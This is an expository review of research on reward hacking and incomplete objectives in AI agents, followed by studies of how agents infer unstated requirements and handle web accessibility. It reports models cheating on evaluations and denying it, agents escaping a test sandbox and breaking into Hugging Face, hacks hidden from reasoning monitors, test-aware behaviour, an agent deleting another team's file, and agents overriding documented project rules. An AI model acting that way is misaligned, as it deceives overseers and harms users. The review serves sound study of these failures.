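Since 2025, researchers have collected a lot of evidence of reward hacking in language models, mostly from tests in which the models write code or carry out tasks on a computer. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early account by the evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task to get impossibly high scores. The models did not misunderstand the task. When METR asked them, they disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would not want it.

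Similar findings continued in 2026. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every coding model it tested tried to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out, even in an environment designed to prevent this.

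Training seems to be part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason through problems. The trained models exploited their instructions 32 to 170 percent more often. The average increase was 301 percent in coding tasks and 43 percent in others, perhaps because much of the training involved code. Letting a model give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular weakness, reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

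In one test, a customer service agent had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured how much more often the agent left out the link when the customer was angry. If a registry's agent did this, the ministry would see excellent ratings and never hear from the people who had failed to get an appointment.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) is closer to the clinic example because it records both the reward a model could see and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The tasks were small grid puzzles written out as text. In one, GPT-5-mini took a shortcut through a hazardous area and averaged 28.1 on the visible reward but only 13.4 on the hidden score. In another, it was supposed to go round a race track but collected reward by stepping on and off the same tile. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on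 the visible reward, which rose while the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

These are toy worlds, and the prompts did not tell the models the goal. Telling one model to complete laps of the track raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. Another model, trained to reason, scored 48 without being told. Stating the missing aim helped the first model a great deal, but not enough for it to do the task well.

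The newest models differ widely in how often they hack the reward. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8 percent of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

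Such rates depend heavily on the test, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, warns against pooling them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a different benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. In one of the benchmark's environments, adding a line saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. This quick, tentative experiment suggests that a model may score low partly because it recognises the test.

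### Training on written reasoning

Developers can also train a model on its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This can create a new proxy problem, because the model may stop writing about shortcuts but still take them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from an existing training run, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61 percent, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

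If those signs are a fair count of actual hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that training on the reasoning caused the change.

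### Loopholes and incomplete objectives

Most of this evidence is about loopholes, which let a system score well without doing what the objective was meant to describe. A registry agent that booked and cancelled the same slot all day to raise its count would be exploiting a loophole, and an official who watched it would object at once.

An agent that moves staff from the help desk to online booking is different, because it is faithfully pursuing an incomplete objective. Each booking is real and goes to somebody who wants the vaccine. The official could watch the screen all day and approve of everything, because the excluded users never appear on it.

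Researchers do not always separate reward hacking from negative side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, following earlier work, use "reward hacking" only for loopholes and "negative side effects" for the harm that follows when designers leave out something important. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for any behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, which covers both. Gray Swan's test also seems to include both. In an example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

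The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers can close a loophole by repairing the scoring code, and they can monitor a system for tampering. But an incomplete objective may involve neither a bug nor deception. A model that never cheated could still take the last hour from the help desk, unless somebody added users' need for it to the objective or protected it with a minimum, or the model inferred that need without being told.

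## How AI agents read incomplete instructions

People now give AI systems most of their objectives in ordinary sentences, such as "build a registry where adults can book a vaccination". No such sentence covers everything the result has to do. An agent can do only what the sentence says, or it can try to work out what else matters. People working under a contract have the same choice, and economists and lawyers have studied for decades how they handle it.

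### Implied terms

A complete contract would state what a worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such contracts are routinely impossible to write, and that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, writing down the foreseeable ones takes time, and a court cannot enforce a term about something it cannot observe. The parties also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Even a simple agreement to deliver peas next Tuesday doesn't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

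Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, but at work there is a vase in its path. Its reward doesn't account for vases, so it knocks the vase over. A woman hired on the same terms would walk around it. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed, even though her contract doesn't cover vases either. Law and custom add these implied terms to the written contract.

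Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that robust AI alignment will require systems that can consult outside norms in a similar way. They do not think developers can simply build in one community's norms, because norms vary and depend on the situation. For example, if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred and believe breaking it will harm them.

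Language models have since learned a lot about norms from text, and a current one would probably know to avoid the vase. But a model that knows a norm may still fail to apply it partway through a long task. The norms people actually follow can also leave somebody out. For example, CoWIN's captcha had no audio option, even though the people who built it worked under a constitution that guarantees equality.

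### Stated, inferred and true requirements

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., October 2026) introduced TiGanEval, a benchmark that measures how well agents work out what an instruction leaves unsaid. In its running example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the response was lost. An agent that adds the retry as requested will therefore charge customers twice.

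The stated requirements are those in the owner's instruction. The true requirements are the conditions in the world that must hold for the task to succeed, whether or not the owner knows them, so they are closer to needs than to statements. Here they include charging each order exactly once. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones, which it can revise as it reads the project's files and runs its code.

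Each true requirement rᵢ is a check that gives 1 if the delivered work x passes and 0 if it fails. With five requirements, the outcome is their product:

U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × r₃(x) × r₄(x) × r₅(x)

U is 1 only when all five pass. An agent shows literal execution when it infers no requirements beyond the stated ones. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" when it delivers work with U = 1 from a partial instruction. Such an agent has to find the missing requirements before the user does. Otherwise, the shop's owner will learn about the double charges from angry customers.

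TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, such as running a machine learning experiment. The partial instruction covers none of the five true requirements in 39 percent of the tasks, one in 50 percent and two in the remaining 11 percent. Human reviewers ran agents on every task and checked that the code, records or test runs contained enough evidence to infer each requirement, and that no file stated a requirement outright.

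The language model GPT-5.6-Terra plays a user who has a role in the project and a partial, sometimes mistaken, understanding of the task. The agent can ask the user questions, but the user answers from that same understanding. The agent can submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the user learns of one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new instruction. Neither the user nor the agent sees the list of requirements or the scores.

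### What the agents missed

The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each of eight frontier models met all five requirements.

| Model | Full instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, after four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
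| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 |

On the first attempt, every model scored between 53 and 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. Four smaller models did badly even with the full instruction, so their results are weak evidence of how models read instructions.

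The all-or-nothing score overstates the loss. GPT-5.6-Sol met 89 percent of the individual requirements with the full instruction and 49 percent with the partial one. Across the eight models, this share fell by 23 to 43 percentage points. The partial instructions covered about 14 percent of the requirements on average, so the models met many that were never mentioned. Competent code would probably satisfy some of these even if the models had not inferred them.

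To help separate the two, Liu and colleagues also gave each model a literal prompt as a control, telling it to treat the instruction as the complete specification and infer nothing beyond it. On the first attempt, models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when told to treat the instruction as evidence than when given the literal prompt. A developer can make that change with a few sentences in an agent's standing instructions.

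Making agents plan before acting did not help. Of the three models tested this way, GPT-5.6-Luna completed as many tasks as it did without planning, while Kimi-K3 completed three fewer and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash two fewer. Those differences are too small to show that planning does harm. The agents often stopped exploring early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

Feedback helped mainly with the problems the user reported. After the first submission, the frontier models fixed 37 to 59 percent of the reported requirements by the next attempt, but met at most 18 percent of the remaining ones before the user reported them. An agent may fix the specific incident a user complains about without finding the rule behind it.

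Liu and colleagues then audited 100 failed attempts across all twelve models. In 72 of them, the main fault was mishandling evidence that the agent had or could have obtained:

- In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended it through later submissions.
- In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it.
- In 11, it repaired the reported case and left the underlying rule unmet.
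- In 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the test that would have settled the matter.

Most of the other 28 were breakdowns, such as an agent repeating the same action until its budget ran out.

The partial instruction did less harm in the software tasks, which were easier than the research tasks. Frontier models given the partial instruction met 56 to 81 percent as many software requirements as they did with the full one, compared with 30 to 66 percent for research. An agent can often discover that code violates a requirement by running something, but a badly designed study runs without errors, so the agent has to find the problem by reading. A registry that excludes people is more like the badly designed study, because every booking that anyone manages to start may go through without errors.

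The test included no Claude or Gemini models and nothing from OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so it doesn't show how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do. A high score would also be only partly reassuring for the registry, because an excluded person's needs, unlike the requirements in TiGanEval, can seldom be found in the project.

### Omissions in real requests

Real users leave a lot out too. Liu and colleagues took 100 random sessions from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. Annotators judged that 56 percent of the initial instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. They also thought an agent could have inferred in advance 52 percent of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

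For the second figure, the annotators took into account everything that had happened in the session up to that point, including errors and early results, so an agent could not necessarily have inferred half of the missing requirements at the start. The agent would have had to learn the other 48 percent from the user or from some source outside the session.

In the full collection of almost 18,000 sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users made up for this by stepping in themselves. In about 46 percent of turns they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, and in another 4.5 percent they interrupted it. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. The users were developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and they were probably early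 adopters.

Such close attention may be getting rarer. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20 percent to more than 50 percent. Users kept more of the agent's lines in these sessions, either because the code was better or because they checked it less. The code also introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code written by people. A sighted developer trying out the program wouldn't see a vulnerability, just as they wouldn't see that a button has no label for a screen reader.

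### Asking and inferring

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask the user or look for the answer itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from software tasks and gave the complete version to a simulated user. Models that could question this user performed up to 74 percent better than models that could not, but this result depends on a user who knows every answer.

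Agents do much worse when the gaps appear only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent has to find the number of "quick pit stops" but isn't told how quick a stop has to be. The agent can ask questions through a tool, which returns a missing piece of information only if the question is about that piece.

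The four models tested solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks when they had all the information. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5 percent. On the software engineering tasks, none solved more than 10 percent. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well ask better questions.

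Trinh and colleagues also scored the questions. Precision, P, is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap. Recall, R, is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. The score combines them as

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80 percent but its precision is only 8 percent, so it scores 14.5 percent. The scoring is deliberately harsh because answering 50 questions can take a person as much work as doing the task herself.

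The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex seldom asked questions and resolved only 14 percent of the gaps in the database tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59 percent, but nearly two-thirds of its questions did not address a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

Training can improve how agents handle incomplete instructions. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each question about a gap in the instructions, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also improved at software engineering, and vice versa.

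In HiL-Bench, the user has the missing information, and the annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. The agent still has to investigate to find out what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues took away the tools for exploring the databases, the share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved fell from 61 to 11 percent. In TiGanEval, the missing information is in the project and the user does not have it, so the agent has to work out what is missing and also find the answer there.

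*DiscoverLLM* (2026) observes that people are often vague because they have not decided what they want and need to see some possibilities first. The method trains a model to offer varied options while the user's intentions are unclear, then refine one option as those intentions become clearer. In a study with 75 people, it made conversations more satisfying and more efficient than the baselines did.

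Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, suggest combining the two remedies, asking people for their goals and inferring them. They cite a 2008 study in which people often failed to list objectives that they later recognised as important, so asking is not enough. A system may also be unable to observe a person's priorities and constraints, which limits what it can infer. They propose that the system suggest goals and people decide which ones to adopt, but they have not tested this.

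The right remedy depends on where the missing information is:

| Who or what has the information | Example from the registry | What the agent can do | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Which illnesses give priority | Ask | Ambig-SWE, HiL-Bench |
| The project | Logs show that bookings from older phones fail | Investigate | TiGanEval |
| Nobody yet | Whether one person should be able to book for a whole family | Show some options | DiscoverLLM |
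| People outside the project | How a woman without a phone could book | Tell the user that somebody has to ask her | None of these |

### When the user does not know who is affected

Suppose a health official asks an agent for an app that lets adults book vaccinations. The agent asks whether there should be another way to book. The official and all his colleagues book everything on their phones, so he replies that the app will be enough. The agent asked about a real gap, but the answer is wrong. The agent is now worse off than before it asked, because the official has confirmed the mistaken assumption and the agent has less reason to revisit it.

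A question that includes some information may work better. If the agent writes that many older adults in the country have no smartphone and asks how they will book, the official at least has something to check. The agent can know this from its training data even if no file in the project mentions it. This kind of inference may be the most useful for a public service, but TiGanEval doesn't measure it because all of its requirements have evidence in the workspace.

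General knowledge cannot replace fieldwork with the people affected, though, and a coding agent can usually do no more than point out that nobody seems to have done any.

Asking also reveals only what the user wants. If the official knows about the adults without phones and has decided that serving them costs too much, he will answer accurately and they will still be left out.

### How far to go beyond the words

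Liu and colleagues argue, though others disagree, that an agent should treat the instruction as evidence about the outcome the user needs, and judge its own work by that outcome. The case for this gets stronger as agents work longer without supervision, because the user has fewer chances to correct a literal reading before it does harm, such as charging a shop's customers twice.

The other side gives more weight to predictability and authority. An agent that looks beyond the literal instructions may guess wrong, and TiGanEval itself provides evidence of this. The most common failure in the audit was an agent substituting its own rule for one the project had documented. This happened two and a half times as often as an agent following the owner's mistaken belief, though both figures are small and come only from failures.

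An agent can reasonably fill a gap in its instructions on its own when the change is easy to undo, but should be much more reluctant when it is not. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the ministry would also want people to be able to book by telephone. If the ministry wants this and the agent leaves it out, the loss is 10 units. If the ministry doesn't want it and the agent adds it, the loss from having to remove it is 5 units. The expected loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for leaving it out and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for adding it, so adding it is better. Asking is better still if the loss from asking is less than 1 unit and the ministry knows what it wants. But suppose the agent would have to publish a telephone number straight away, and the loss from an unwanted number that nobody answers is 50 units. The expected loss from adding it is then 0.2 × 50 = 10, so leaving it out is better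 than adding it.

An agent may be right about what would help people and still lack the authority to decide it. For example, a telephone line needs staff, and someone accountable has to take them from other work. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

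There is also a safety argument for staying close to the instructions. If a model is supposed to do only what people tell it, any departure is a sign that something has gone wrong. Departures are harder for overseers to interpret when the model is supposed to act on its own idea of a good outcome, because they could reflect either a fault or good judgement.

The two sides disagree less about cases like the shop. Avoiding a double charge is part of retrying a payment properly, and practically every owner would want it. TiGanEval was designed around such cases, since each requirement had to be necessary for any reasonable owner of the project. A benchmark built this way cannot settle the harder cases, where a reasonable owner might refuse.

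### "Build a phone-only registry"

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents about how their models should behave, and neither wants them to follow instructions purely literally. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

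Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's warning against two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond to an overlooked consequence, and it may raise the matter. It should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

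Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document says Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Claude should also respect reasonable product decisions by the businesses that use it, and care about the people its actions affect as well as those it talks to. Anthropic describes the document as offering heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values, which leaves much to Claude's judgement.

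Suppose an official tells each company's model to "build a phone-only registry". The phrase could mean booking through a smartphone app or booking by telephone call, which would also serve people with the most basic phones. Under either document, the model should probably ask the official which he means, because he knows the answer and the two systems have little in common.

If he means an app, "only" is an explicit restriction, so the model no longer has a gap to fill. OpenAI's Spec seems to call for the model to warn him that adults without smartphones will be unable to book, perhaps suggest an addition such as a desk at each clinic, and let him decide. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the Spec's five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. That gives the model a reason to mention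 these adults even if the official shows no interest in them, but it does not authorise the model to secretly add a second way of booking.

Claude's constitution probably leads to much the same behaviour. Claude should point out the missing adults, as it would the second bug, and leave the decision to the official. Claude's reasons would differ somewhat. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character. A model that cares about the people affected might press the point harder, or raise it again when the official asks for the next feature. If the official still insisted on the app alone after hearing the warning, both models would most likely build it.

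A small change in the instruction would give the model more options. "Build a registry with phone booking" doesn't rule out other ways to book, so the model could also let clinic staff enter bookings for other people. This feature would be easy to add and remove, and the model could explain it in a sentence. The ministry would still decide whether to hire the staff.

These predictions are based on what the companies want, and models do not always behave that way. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also points out that users can now override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects. Even a model that gives the warning may put it in the last paragraph of a long summary, after it has built the app, and an official who checks only whether the app works may never read it.

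## Accessibility when the instruction does not mention it

An official who asks an agent for a booking site probably won't mention blind users. Accessibility is the best-measured example of a need that instructions leave out, because it has an agreed list of requirements and free software can check some of them in seconds. Most other unstated needs have no such list, which makes them hard to study.

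### The guidelines and what software can check

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The guidelines consist of success criteria, which are statements about a page that a tester can judge true or false.

Criterion 1.4.3, for example, requires enough contrast between text and its background. The contrast ratio is

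(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white gives 1.05/0.05, or 21, and ordinary text needs at least 4.5. On a white page, the grey with the colour code 767676 passes at 4.54 and the next lighter grey, 777777, fails at 4.48, though hardly anyone could tell them apart. The rule helps people with low vision. It makes no difference to someone who hears the page through a screen reader.

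Criterion 2.5.3, "Label in Name", requires the name that assistive software uses for a button or link to contain the words people see on the screen. If a button shows "Book now" but its name in the code is "Reserve appointment", voice-control software may not find it when someone says "Book now".

Automated checkers such as axe-core and WAVE test a page against rules based on these criteria. They handle contrast well because it is mostly arithmetic. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such tools are precise on the rules they cover but miss violations that depend on context, such as whether an error message explains the error. HTTP Archive, a project that scans millions of websites each month, cites a British government comparison in which every popular tool found fewer than half of the accessibility errors.

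For each image on a page, a screen reader reads out a description that the developer has put in the code. Software can detect the crudest bad descriptions. WebAIM (2025), an American organisation that audits popular websites, found that 13.4 percent of the described images on their home pages had questionable or repetitive descriptions, such as "image" or a file name. *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs* (Calò, Gurita and De Russis, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that a picture described only as "image" passes every automated check. But a simple rule would not detect that a photograph of a clinic's entrance has a description of its car park.

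Calò and colleagues had language models look for such empty or misleading text in 300 interfaces that older models had written, and the models found 541 cases. This count is rough because the judging models miss some faults and may report others that aren't real. They found 80 to 92 percent of 721 faults that the researchers had planted, but this test didn't measure how many of their reports were unfounded. Four human experts couldn't settle that either, because they agreed with each other only somewhat more often than chance would predict. They differed, for example, on whether "Submit" is a clear enough label on a page with only one form.

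### Ninety websites built by coding agents

"Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI system while reading little or none of the code. Someone who works this way will not notice a missing label and may not know to ask for one. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, tested what coding agents do in this situation.

The researchers wrote prompts for a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. Each prompt listed features in detail but did not mention accessibility. Three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) built 30 versions of each site using four models: GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. Software then worked through the tasks on each site, such as creating a recipe, while three automated checkers examined the pages, because some faults appear only after a user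 opens a form or a chart.

Eighty of the 90 sites got a perfect score on the functional tests, but none of the 90 was fully accessible. The table shows the six criteria that the most sites failed.

| Criterion | Sites that failed | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 90 | Pale dates, captions and button text |
| Name, role, value | 58 | Form fields and buttons without a usable name in the code |
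| Info and relationships | 37 | Structure that people can see but the code does not express |
| Label in name | 36 | A button showing the site's name but named "Go to course catalog" in the code |
| Language of page | 29 | No stated language, so a screen reader may use the wrong pronunciation |
| Keyboard | 22 | Scrolling areas that people cannot reach without a mouse |

No site was fully accessible, but that standard is strict, since a single pale caption is enough to fail. The number of flagged elements per site ranged from two to 425, with an average of about 80. The standard is lenient about descriptions, though, because a site full of meaningless ones could still pass all three checkers. The language fault appeared in 29 of the 30 course catalogues and nowhere else, which suggests that it came from something in that project's setup rather than a general weakness.

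The choice of model affected the study's accessibility scores. Sites built with Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 92.9 out of 100, and those built with GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 84.8. But when the same combination of agent and model was run three times, the best and worst scores differed by 6.6 points on average, so a single site is not a reliable measure of a model. The researchers found no significant effect from the choice of agent or from telling the model to reason harder.

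The agents evidently had knowledge of accessibility. Of the 81 runs with readable reasoning, 39 mentioned it at least once, for example in notes about labels or keyboard access. Yet no run checked for it. Nearly half of the agents' actions were checks, but these tested what the prompt had asked for, and a missing label does not make any of those tests fail.

### What happened when the agents had a guide

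Huq and colleagues then rebuilt 24 of the sites with each of two popular "Skills", files of guidance that an agent can consult as it works. One covered accessibility in general, and the other covered only contrast and included scripts for measuring it. They edited both Skills so that the agent would use them after building a site, without a reminder from the user.

| | No guide | General guide | Contrast guide |
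|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements failing the contrast rule | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Functional correctness | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Runs that checked accessibility | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

The general guide raised the accessibility score by about 4 points but cut functional correctness by 19 points, and by almost 31 on the meal planner. This leaves everyone worse off, including blind users, who gain nothing from a well-labelled button that fails to save a recipe. Huq and colleagues compare the loss with earlier findings that agents write less correct code when they also have to follow rules on style or security. The contrast guide reached a similar accessibility score and lost only 3 points of correctness, so improving accessibility does not seem to require such a large loss. A narrow instruction with a script to run may distract an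 agent less than a long list of principles. Even with the general guide, more than half the runs included no accessibility check.

Some repairs created new barriers. With the general guide, several agents gave buttons longer, more descriptive names in the code that left out the words visible on the screen. These names may help screen reader users, but they break the label-in-name rule and can stop voice control from working.

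Unchecked repairs also went wrong in another experiment. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension in which a small language model restyles pages for the person reading them, who need not wait for the site's owner. Five models produced usable code, but in 100 trials on live websites they made 24 pages better and 20 worse. The researchers then added a loop that accepts a change only if it reduces the number of detected violations, and it rejected all 126 deliberately harmful changes. The loop would still accept a change that reduced detected violations but caused a problem its checks do not cover.

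### A score and three blind testers

The accessibility score in the study by Huq and colleagues combines two fractions:

S = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB)/2)

Violation prevalence (VP) is the share of all elements on the site that have a detected violation. Criterion breadth (CB) is the share of the checkers' criteria that the site violates. The researchers added CB so that one fault repeated many times would not dominate the score.

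The share of faulty elements can still dominate an accessibility score, so a site that some people cannot use can score higher than one they can. Suppose two vaccination registries have 100 elements each and the checkers cover 40 criteria. The first registry has a single fault, a "Book" button that nobody can reach by keyboard, and scores 100 × (1 − (0.01 + 0.025)/2) = 98.25. The second registry's only faults are 30 pale captions, and it scores 100 × (1 − (0.30 + 0.025)/2) = 83.75. Screen reader users normally navigate by keyboard, so a blind woman could book at the second registry but not at the first. A man with low vision who uses a mouse might well find the first one easier.

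Three blind testers tried two sites from each of the three projects, one built with the general guide and one built without a guide. The table covers the three sites built without a guide.

| Site | Flagged elements | Criteria violated | Problems each tester reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 2 | 10, 7, 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2 | 2, 2, 3 |

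The site with the most flagged elements gave the testers the fewest problems, or nearly the fewest, while the meal planner, with 15 flagged elements, gave them far more. The number of criteria violated was no better than the number of flagged elements at predicting how many problems testers would have.

Three sites and three testers are too few to show how closely the score follows experience in general. The planner also had long forms to fill in, which gave the testers more chances to run into trouble. Part of the mismatch arises because about 78 percent of the flagged elements across the 90 sites had poor contrast, which these testers would not have noticed. No single number can describe a site's accessibility for both these testers and people with low vision, who might have ranked the sites quite differently but were not included in the study.

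Huq and colleagues rightly treat the sessions as confirmation that the sites had real barriers. All three sites scored in the top quarter for their project, yet every tester found at least two problems on each. The general guide helped a little: the testers reported 32 problems in total on the sites built with it and 38 on the others. The testers did the same tasks on both versions, so practice may have made the second version seem easier.

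### Training a model on a checker's results

If a registry had both the 30 pale captions and the unreachable button, a model trained on this score would gain 16.25 points by fixing the captions and 1.75 by fixing the button. It could also raise the score without fixing anything. Adding 100 faultless but useless elements to the registry with the pale captions would halve the prevalence and raise the score from 83.75 to 91.25. WebAIM warns against relying on error density because extra elements make a page look better without removing any barriers.

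Researchers have already trained a model on checker results. Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A11YN*, gave a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 6,800 requests for web pages and ran axe-core on each page it produced. The reward was

r = 2 − (0.1 × minor + 0.2 × moderate + 0.3 × serious + 0.4 × critical)

where each word stands for the number of elements with a violation of that severity, and the lowest possible reward was zero. A page with four moderate violations and one critical one would earn 2 − (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are arbitrary. Because this reward counts violations instead of dividing them by the number of elements, padding a page would not raise it, though leaving out features might.

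On 300 new requests, weighted violations per page element fell from 0.38 to 0.15. Two larger models of the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.27 and 0.29. Moderate violations fell by 80 percent, serious ones by 51 percent and critical ones by 40 percent, so the model improved least on the most heavily weighted faults. Its biggest gain was in putting content inside marked regions such as "main" and "navigation", which let screen reader users jump around a page. GPT-4.1 rated the pages 3.6 out of 5 for appearance and relevance both before and after training, which suggests that the model was not simply building less.

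Some of this improvement is surely real, because text that passes the contrast test is easier to read. But Yoon and colleagues measured success with the same checker that supplied the reward, and no disabled person tried the pages. They also claim more about links than their evidence supports. Links without readable text fell from 129 to 47, which they take as a sign that the model writes descriptive link text, but the axe-core rule requires only some text, so a link that reads "click here" would pass. Calò and colleagues warn about this problem. A model rewarded for including a description learns little about making it useful, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

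One remedy is to compare the reward with what happens when somebody uses the interface. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) trained a model to generate small interfaces for tasks such as changing a flight. At first, a language model judged the code, and it could give high marks to plausible interfaces whose controls did not work. The researchers had a simulated user operate the interfaces, looked for cases where the reward was high but the task failed, and revised the reward twice. The final version also included a score for accessibility. Trained with that version, the model completed 36 percent of attempts, up from 28 percent before this stage of training.

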